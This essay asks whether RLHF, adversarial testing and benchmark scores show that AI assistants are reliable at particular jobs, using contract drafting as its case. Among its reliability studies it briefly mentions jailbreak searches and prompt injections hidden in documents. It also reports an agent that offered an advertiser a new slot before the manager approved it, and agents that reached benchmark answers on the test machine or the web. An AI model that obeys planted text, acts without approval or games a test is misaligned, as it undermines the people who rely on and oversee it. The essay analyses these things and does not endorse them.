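# Do RLHF and adversarial testing make AI assistants reliable at specific tasks?

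## The question and the argument behind it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models (programs that produce text piece by piece) that developers have trained to follow instructions and answer users. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Before release, the developer also has testers try to make the model fail (adversarial testing, or red-teaming) and fixes failures they find. It then publishes scores, which are usually better than its previous model's.

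Someone who wants an assistant for one job, such as drafting contracts or writing up a patient's visit, cares about task reliability, which is roughly how often the assistant will do that job properly in the conditions in which they will use it. Training methods, attack tests and published scores all have some bearing on task reliability, but none of them measures it. Inferring task reliability from them takes an argument with several steps that can fail.

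### The contract case

Suppose a law firm wants an assistant to write first drafts of commercial contracts. A lawyer will type in the terms the client has agreed to, attach an earlier contract to follow, and get back a draft to review. A bad draft might leave out the cap on liability the client asked for, or carry over the notice period from the old contract. The text would still read smoothly, so a lawyer would have to notice the error.

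The partner in charge reads what the developer has published. The launch page for OpenAI's September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes "targeted training for professional environments" and documents that follow a business's own templates. It also includes long tables of scores and describes internal and external attack testing. On the same page, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, praises the model for spotting unsupported assumptions and turning gaps in the record into concrete drafting positions. By November, the partner can read two more OpenAI publications. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the successor as "A new standard for professional work", and *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's legal product placed first in an evaluation covering 24 areas of law.

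The trade press draws on the same material. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cited a test that covers 55 professional "subdomains", including some aspects of legal work. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6%. The article granted that such a score is not good enough for a model to take over a whole stream of legal work, but added that the technology was improving quickly. This reading, though natural, treats a result from dozens of occupations as evidence about one of them.

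The statements the partner has read may all be true, but most of them compare a model with its predecessor or its rivals. The partner's question is about absolute performance, namely whether the drafts will be good enough often enough.

### How a developer makes an assistant

In the first stage, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include public web pages, material from partners, source code, conversations of users who have not opted out, and synthetic text that OpenAI generated with its earlier models. Legal and government sites were among the main kinds that OpenAI's crawler visited, so the model has very probably processed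 many contracts before anyone asks it for one.

A model with only this training continues a text, and answers a request only by accident. A lawyer who asked it for a lease might get a lease or a forum thread about leases. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on these methods, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, produced George W. Bush's name, followed by a mention of the governor of Florida, some dated news items and other scraps typical of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, produced two plain sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

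Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after the text-prediction stage. It usually starts with demonstrations. People write requests with good responses, and the model trains on those pairs, still by predicting the next token, until answering becomes its normal behaviour. Developers also commission examples of skilled work. OpenAI reports that experienced professionals helped create data representing real-world knowledge work, but doesn't list their professions.

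RLHF comes next in the standard recipe, which the RLHF Book traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. People compare two or more answers to the same request and say which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that stands in for human preference. The assistant then generates answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the contract case, a person might compare two versions of an indemnity clause and choose one. The choice shows that person's preference, but whether the chosen clause would also hold up in a dispute depends on who chose it and how closely they read.

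Post-training no longer relies on human feedback alone. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, as in much of mathematics and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach its models to work through a long chain of reasoning before they respond. In contract drafting, a program can check only some of the work. It can confirm that each defined term has a definition, but it has no simple way to confirm that a warranty protects the buyer. So a firm that hears a model was trained with "human feedback" has learned about only one of several training methods, and developers seldom publish how much they used each one.

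Adversarial testing runs alongside the later stages. Testers try to make the model fail, and the developer studies what they find. For GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used expert and outside testers. It also used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its refusals on a wide range of forbidden requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, applies a remedy and tests again. OpenAI says it also trained GPT-6 Astra to resist malicious instructions generated by an automated attacker called GPT-Red, while still completing legitimate work. Some of those attacks were prompt injections, in which a document or web page that the assistant reads contains text meant to redirect it. This risk matters to a law firm because its assistant may read drafts written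 by the other side.

When a developer releases a model, it publishes a launch page. OpenAI also publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety tests and known weaknesses. Both documents may change after release. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and amended it several times that month, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. By November the company was selling a newer model.

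### From the model to the system in use

The law firm will use a deployed system rather than a model alone. The system includes the model's standing instructions, the search that fetches documents for it, its other tools, its filters, and the people who review its output. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much a vendor can add. Harvey's product gives the model court information, the firm's own documents and case law research. A separate panel stores each lawyer's preferences, such as colour-coding issues by priority or favouring EDGAR, the US database of company filings, in research. Some firms also add their own tools. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, describes one at Sullivan & Cromwell that uses the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents to review new deals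 and propose changes to the text.

Any of these parts can cause a failure or prevent one. If the search fetches a superseded template, a model that follows its input perfectly will draft the wrong contract. The client still gets a sound document if the model drops a clause and the reviewing lawyer restores it. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) therefore holds that an assessor has to evaluate the system prompt (the standing instructions), retrieval, filters and routing as well as the model. He adds that the accuracy of the responses alone cannot establish the reliability of a workflow that includes retrieval, tools or human review.

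Astra for Law illustrates the size of the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the product as GPT-6 Astra combined with settings, tools and context for legal work. As Riley points out, it is not a new model. OpenAI added instructions for legal analysis and a search index of US legal sources covering more than 230 million web addresses. It then tested Astra for Law against GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search on the same 200 legal research questions from a Vals AI benchmark, with both at their highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed the overall correctness check on 38.7% of the questions, and Astra for Law passed on 54%. The same model's results therefore differed by about 15 points depending on its setup. The comparison used the September versions and tested research, not drafting.

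A published score, then, applies to the configuration that produced it. OpenAI notes on its launch page that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its system prompts and tools differ. The scores are also the model's best at any level of reasoning effort, and a firm may well use a cheaper level. The safety scores, by contrast, may understate how well the complete system resists attack, because OpenAI ran many of those tests without the safeguards that surround the model in production.

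### Four premises and a conclusion

If the partner decides, on the strength of this reading, that the assistant can be trusted with contracts, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. RLHF moves the model towards correct and useful work.
2. Adversarial testing finds and removes the failures that users would meet.
3. The gains transfer to tasks that the training did not cover.
4. Scores on general evaluations, tests meant to compare models across many uses, track performance on the task in hand.

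Conclusion: the assistant is reliable at that task.

Hardly anyone states the full argument. Buyers tend to assemble it from separate statements, each of which a developer can defend. It makes enough sense to deserve a proper examination.

If the people who compare drafts generally prefer the better one, then RLHF trains the assistant to write better drafts. But they may not be able to tell which draft is better. A missing clause is harder to notice than a clumsy sentence, and a rater who has ten minutes will notice less than a lawyer who has an afternoon.

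Adversarial testing helps the firm to the extent that attackers look for the same failures its lawyers would run into. Both groups might find, for example, that the model obeys instructions planted in an attachment. A wrong notice period is different because the model can give one in response to an ordinary request.

No developer can train on every firm's templates, clients and local law, so reliability at specific tasks depends a good deal on whether gains from training transfer to new cases. Some gains are plausibly general. Closer attention to instructions, for example, should help with a lease as much as with a spreadsheet. Other gains may apply only to cases like the examples that produced them, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart from the outside.

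The claim about scores concerns evidence, while the other three concern causes. If it held strongly enough, the firm could rely on the table of scores and ignore how the model was made. For that, models that do better on a broad test would also have to draft better contracts, and the firm would need a way to convert 59.3% across 55 fields into an expected number of bad drafts.

If all four premises hold only in part, the conclusion does not automatically hold in part too. Suppose an older assistant made a serious error in one contract draft in five, and the new one does so in one in ten. Training helped, testing removed some faults, the improvement carried over to contracts, and the general score rose as the error rate fell. A firm that can tolerate only one bad draft in a hundred would still be wrong to rely on the new assistant. Partly true premises are much stronger evidence that a system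 has improved than that it is good enough. OpenAI made a related point in the system card about its own alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its users' intentions. It wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The assistant could also be reliable at contracts even if one of the premises is false. For example, RLHF might contribute little to legal accuracy, which might come mostly from the model's earlier training on legal text, a good search index and a careful reviewer. Evidence against a premise therefore removes one reason to believe the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

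For this reason it makes sense to test the conclusion directly as well. The firm could take a representative sample of its past instructions, run them through the system exactly as it means to use it, and have lawyers check each draft against written requirements. The share of drafts that fail estimates how often the system would fail in the firm's own use, without relying on any of the four premises. Zhao similarly distinguishes benchmark scores in general from claims about reliability in operation, but says a benchmark can help support such a claim when its tasks match the intended use or someone can justify the connection.

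The indirect argument persists because direct tests also have drawbacks. They take up lawyers' time, and small ones miss rare errors. If a system spoils one draft in fifty, and each draft is independent, it has more than a one-in-three chance of completing a fifty-draft test without a failure. The results also go out of date. OpenAI launched Astra for Law on September 17, 2026 and released an updated version on November 17, so a firm that finished a careful trial in October had tested the earlier version. The firm could repeat the trial, or it could assume that the newer version drafts contracts at least as well because it has higher scores, which again relies on the premise about general scores.

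## What it means for an assistant to be reliable at a task

Software engineers have for decades defined reliability as the probability that a program operates without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to language models, which handle separate requests rather than running continuously, by replacing the period with a number of tasks. An assistant's reliability is then the probability that it completes the next n tasks without a failure, given a particular pattern of use. To measure this for legal drafting, a law firm must first decide what makes a draft bad and which drafts to count.

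An assistant's reliability can be measured as the chance that it succeeds at its next n tasks in a row. That chance falls quickly as n grows. An assistant that succeeds on 95% of tasks has only about a 36% chance of succeeding at twenty in a row, if its failures are independent.

### What counts as a failure

Zhao, who also worked on that paper, argues that anyone who claims an assistant is reliable has to specify the service users require, what counts as one use, and which failures matter. His example is a support assistant that reads a customer's account summary and the company's policies and answers billing questions. It can escalate a dispute to a human but cannot change an account. One use is a conversation about one dispute, which ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, the assistant escalates, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a set limit. The company has to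 decide in advance whether an escalation counts as a success.

The choice of unit can greatly change the measured reliability. If an assistant gets 99% of contract clauses right and its errors are independent, about a third of its forty-clause contracts will contain at least one bad clause. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99%, but a firm that sends out whole contracts needs to know the error rate per contract.

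Failures also differ in severity, so an awkward phrase, an unresolved request and materially wrong advice should not count equally. Zhao's example therefore limits only serious failures, such as wrong billing guidance, the disclosure of private account details or a false report that a dispute is settled. The company will accept the assistant only if the evidence shows that these occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. In his invented test result, the estimate is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the assistant doesn't pass. A law firm might similarly need separate limits for different failures, tolerating a clumsy recital in one draft in five but a missing liability cap in only one in a thousand.

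Someone or something must then judge each result. Engineers call the judging procedure the oracle. For contracts it might be a lawyer with a checklist, a program that looks for undefined terms, or another language model. Any of them can overlook a failure or reject good work. If the lawyer doesn't notice that the cap is missing, the firm records a success even though the client has a bad contract. The measured failure rate also depends on the checklist, so it may change if the firm revises the checklist halfway through a trial, even if the assistant stays the same.

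### How often each request comes up

Two firms can use the same assistant, judge it by the same checklist and still see different failure rates, because they ask it for different things. The operational profile describes this part of the problem. It lists the kinds of request that occur in a particular use and gives the probability of each. In a simplified form of Zhao's formula, the probability that the next request ends in failure is

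P(failure) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

where the sum runs over every possible request x. P(x) is the probability that x is the next request. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Zhao's version assumes that the system always answers x in the same way. An assistant may not, in which case F(x) can stand for its probability of failing on x. Either way, a failure on a common request adds more to the total than a failure on a rare one.

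Zhao illustrates the effect with results that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues collected for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It scored 90.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from high-school exams. If nine requests in ten resemble BoolQ and one resembles RACE-H, the expected success rate is 0.9 × 90.9 + 0.1 × 55.2, or about 87%. If the proportions are reversed, the same model's expected success rate falls to about 59%.

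Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, is less sensitive to the mix. It scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same two tests, which gives about 89% and 85% for the same mixes. GPT-4o did slightly better on the yes/no questions, but by these scores it would be the more reliable choice only if those questions made up more than 97% of requests.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose the weights in these mixes to illustrate the calculation, and nobody measured how often real users ask either kind of question. The 55.2% is also a little odd, since the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0% on the same test. The calculation would work equally well with other numbers, but the example is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

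A profile can also hide how much results vary with the wording of a request. One lawyer may write out full instructions for a lease, while another who wants the same document sends two hurried lines with a typo. Zhao cites an experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The experiment shows that such differences can be very large, but not how often users would run into them. A trial that uses one tidy wording for each task could still miss many of the failures that busy people's prompts cause.

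### Capability, safety and security

Capability is what a system can do, and people often demonstrate it with a good result on a hard problem. A benchmark score usually measures accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions. It is evidence of reliability only to the extent that the test resembles the way the assistant will be used.

Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. An assistant can be safe or reliable without being both. One that refuses half of all drafting requests, and says so clearly, may be safe but is unreliable. Another might produce a thousand sound contracts and then send one client's confidential terms to the other side, which might be ruinous even though its failure rate would be tiny.

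Security deals with deliberate threats. Attackers look for inputs that make the assistant fail and change them when the defences change, so its average performance on ordinary requests doesn't show what they can achieve. Tests designed to find failures also don't show how often ordinary users will encounter them.

### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose two assistants each succeed on 80% of attempts. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once would give them roughly the same score.

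| | Always solves the same 80% | Has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved on all five of five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The last row uses the outcome consistency measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average across tasks. The first assistant scores 1 overall because p is 1 on the tasks it solves and 0 on the others, and both values give a score of 1. The second has p = 0.8 on every task, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. A task on which exactly half the runs succeed scores 0.

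Over a long stream of new tasks from the same mix, both assistants fail one time in five, so by the formula above they are equally reliable. But the first is easier to manage. If it fails on every lease with a break clause and on nothing else, the firm can find that out, give those leases to a person, and rely on the assistant for the rest. The second assistant's failures have no such pattern, so the firm can't tell in advance which tasks to give to a person, although the assistant may still do well if someone can recognise a bad draft and ask for another.

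Consistency is useful but not good in itself, because an assistant that fails every task every time also scores 1. The measured score also depends on the number of runs. With only five runs per task, chance agreement would raise the second assistant's measured score to about 0.49 on average.

### How reliability has changed across models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used this measure and eleven others to study agents, which are assistants that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24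 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group then varied the conditions. It had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typos. It injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with a probability of 20%. It also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the records of the runs and flagged broken rules, such as a refund for the wrong amount.

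| Measure | What it records | Result across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike | Modest, with little improvement |
| Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of step | Fairly stable |
| Order of actions | Whether the steps come in the same order | Clearly less stable than the choice |
| Resource use | Whether runs cost about the same | Varied widely, above all on GAIA |
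| Tool faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Changed environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Rephrased instructions | Accuracy kept under paraphrase | Large differences, modest recent gains |
| Calibration | Match between confidence and success rate | Improved noticeably |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
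| Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result | Improved mainly on τ-bench |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Improved markedly |
| Harm severity | Seriousness of the violations that occur | Mostly low to moderate |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An assistant is well calibrated if, among the drafts it rates at 80% confidence, about 80% are good. If it rates every draft at 70% and 70% of them are good, its calibration is perfect, but the ratings can't help a lawyer with time to check only a third of the drafts choose which ones to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate good drafts from bad ones. It is the share of pairs of one good and one bad draft in which the good draft received the higher rating, and guessing would give 0.5.

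The newer models were better at estimating their average success rate, but not reliably better at identifying their own failures. The gain in calibration was also uneven. On τ-bench, the group's plots still showed severe overconfidence in all the agents, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models. For most models there, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers screened out failures no better than setting aside answers at random.

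Rule-breaking fell more clearly, with the most recent models committing far fewer violations on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. The group leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1% could still have a good average.

The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a problem and don't always use the same one.

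The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Neither benchmark involves drafting documents, and the group ran each one through only one agent program. The overall reliability score also depends partly on how it was designed. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, since repeated failure counts as consistent. It is harder to explain away the most accurate agent's discrimination score of 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

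Princeton also corrected two problems for the final version. The original consistency formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, so the preprint's consistency figures are not comparable with the current ones. Some agents had also been able to reach GAIA's answers, either in a file on the test machine or on public websites, and the group blocked that access.

### Newer models

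In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or its successors, so the finding about slow progress describes an earlier generation.

Other tests cover the current one, at least for consistency. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in an office, with other language models playing their coworkers. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, at its highest effort, was the best of eleven models. It completed 68.2% of the 100 tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% in all three. In one task, the agent had to reschedule a television programme and tell an advertiser. On two of three runs, it offered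 the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. On the other run, it got everything right.

These numbers fall between those of the two imaginary assistants. If Astra 6.2 always solved the same tasks, all three figures would be about 68%. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% every time. So it can do some tasks dependably, can't do others, and succeeds only some of the time on a large group.

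A single-run score can also understate how much two models differ in reliability. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models twenty times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 57.4%. When the researchers counted only tasks that a model completed on all twenty attempts, the figures fell to 47.5% and 17.6%, widening the gap from about 9 points to 30. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that, on the same 50 tasks, the share with results that changed between runs ranged from 18% to 46% depending on the model.

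The same effect appears, to a smaller degree, on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When given four tries at each variant, they got all sixteen answers right in an average of 85.8% of families. A model with 97% accuracy that failed at random would do so in only about 61% of families. The models' failures must therefore cluster on particular prompts, which makes them easier to find and avoid.

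Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, and Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that earlier models had gotten wrong, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary office work. They are better evidence of how much success varies between attempts.

### Whether capability will settle the matter

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability needs no separate attention because capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They accept it in the limiting case of a model that is always right, since such a model would be perfectly consistent and could express complete confidence in every answer without misleading anyone.

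They answer that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Until models reach it, two equally accurate models can behave very differently, as the two imaginary assistants do, and an accurate model may still fail when someone rewords the request. They add that imperfect accuracy is likely to persist because the field keeps designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

The last point is weaker than the others. Researchers may keep scores below 100% by writing harder benchmarks, but that doesn't make a standard confidentiality agreement harder to draft. On a narrow task like this, an assistant could improve until its failures are too rare to matter.

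How accurate an assistant must be depends on who checks its work. In *New Paper*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubted that agents built on language models were on course to reach it, but left the question open. They also warned against assuming that the recent trend in reliability would continue in a straight line, since they expected the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. A firm whose lawyers review every draft can accept lower accuracy, provided the lawyers catch the assistant's errors.

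The dispute also reflects different definitions of reliability. The blog post uses "accuracy" for how often an assistant fails and "reliability" for how it fails. In the older engineering sense, reliability measures how often something fails under real conditions of use, so an assistant that fails less often at a given job is more reliable at it, whatever its consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues explain that they could not apply this classical definition to general-purpose agents, which have no fixed set of tasks and no agreed notion of failure. The definition can apply to an assistant that drafts contracts for a law firm, because the firm can specify both the tasks and what counts as failure.

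Assistants may not get better at meeting some requirements as their general capability improves. Barres and colleagues compared their results with an index of overall capability from the research group Epoch AI. The index correlated strongly (r = 0.87) with how often models passed most of the office checks, but only weakly (r = 0.30) with how often they kept information confidential. More reasoning effort reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. The weak correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only eleven models. Still, a law firm that considers a breach of confidence serious would need to test for it separately, even in a model at the top of the general rankings.

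## What RLHF optimises and what it has improved

The first premise in the case for trusting an assistant is that RLHF moves the model towards correct and useful work. RLHF directly raises a score, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the formulas behind that score for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training methods the company reused for ChatGPT.

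### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text. It hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate their responses to about 13,000 requests.

The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since a full ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs.

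The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each comparison as a match between two players. The gap between their scores sets the odds. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to request x, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made more probable. For each pair, it reduces the loss

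loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Suppose a contractor compares two drafts of a termination clause, and the reward model scores draft A at 1.5 and draft B at 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a predicted probability of σ(1), or about 73%, that the contractor prefers A. If the contractor chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the contractor chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

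The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same results. OpenAI therefore had to pick a zero point, and it shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The comparisons therefore don't establish a score at which an answer becomes acceptable. The calculation would have been the same if both drafts had left out the notice period and the contractor had chosen A for its clearer layout.

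The reward model is also an imperfect predictor of preferences. In a test on OpenAI's data, it correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose other comparisons were in its training data, and 69.6% of choices by contractors whose comparisons were not. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor's choice would have. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's judgment per comparison in most cases.

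Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, question why a method developed for matching players in games should work for reward modelling, since developers compare only a few of the possible answers. They supply some of the missing theory by deriving a convergence rate, the speed at which the estimates improve as data accumulates. More data would bring the scores closer to what raters prefer, which helps a law firm to the extent that the raters prefer sound contracts.

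### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last step, the assistant generates answers to another set of requests, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the assistant to increase the average value of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is a request from the training set and y is the assistant's answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, trained on the demonstrations, gives it. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

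Developers need the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answer. Without the penalty, the algorithm tends to find odd answers that score well without being good, a problem called over-optimisation. OpenAI set β to 0.02. At that strength, the penalty cancels a gain of one reward point when the logarithm reaches 50. For a 200-token answer, that means each token has become about 28% more probable on average than under the starting model. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to those trained with a penalty 100 times as strong.

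### What the formula leaves out

The RLHF formula and the formula for a failure rate both average over requests. The RLHF formula averages predicted preference over the developer's training requests rather than the requests of a particular job. Its penalty measures only how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. No term measures how many of a law firm's contracts would contain a serious error.

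Because the formula is an average, its value can rise while serious failures become more common. Suppose an adjustment raises the reward by 0.1 on each of 99 requests and lowers it by 5 on another. The total rises by 4.9, so training favours the adjustment, even if the one bad answer drops the liability cap from a contract.

The requests used to train InstructGPT differed a good deal from those a law firm would make. Most came from customers trying earlier versions of the model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting, and OpenAI excluded data from customers' finished products. For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list, which had begun with OpenAI's own employees. Of the requests that the contractors categorised, nearly half were for generating text, such as a short story, while 4.2% were for a summary and 1.9% were for extracting information. More than 96%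 of the data was in English. OpenAI also removed requests longer than about 1,000 tokens, which would have excluded most requests with an old contract attached.

The raters couldn't see how anyone would use the answers. OpenAI also trained InstructGPT on slightly different priorities from those it used to test it. During training it asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it "really" cared about.

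### What InstructGPT gained and lost

InstructGPT was nevertheless a large improvement on GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, contractors preferred it 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

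The test used requests from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. The requests came from the same source as those used in training, and the raters were mostly the same people, so the test measured something very close to the training target. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of a few individuals.

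Invented facts are closer to what a law firm would worry about. Some of the requests were closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, in which the answer should contain only information from the source. GPT-3 added invented information in 41% of these tasks and InstructGPT in 21%. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable in most professional work. The improvement also combines the effects of the demonstrations and RLHF, so it doesn't show how much the human comparisons contributed.

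On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, the largest GPT-3 model gave answers that were both true and informative 25.1% of the time. Training on demonstrations raised this only to 27.1%, and RLHF then raised it to 68.9%. The gain was much smaller when OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. GPT-3 then scored 24.2% and InstructGPT, the RLHF model, scored 31.5%, partly because InstructGPT more often gave true but uninformative replies.

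RLHF made the model worse on some other public tests. OpenAI countered this by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning, and used this method for the released InstructGPT. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After RLHF | RLHF with text prediction mixed in |
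|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), accuracy | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage), F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, so some of the losses may reflect a change in wording. Training on demonstrations caused most of the loss on DROP, while RLHF caused more of the loss on SQuAD and translation. On the smallest model, making the drift penalty 100 times stronger didn't fix the losses on SQuAD and DROP.

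Ouyang and colleagues argued that public tests of this kind don't reflect how customers used the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. That is a fair defence of the model as a general assistant, but the losses would still have mattered to a firm that mainly wanted answers about a contract.

The finished model also made mistakes that the researchers could partly trace to its training. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility. The model also did worse on requests with several constraints, such as one for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and a contract usually has many more constraints than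 that.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the model averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from the text-prediction stage of training.

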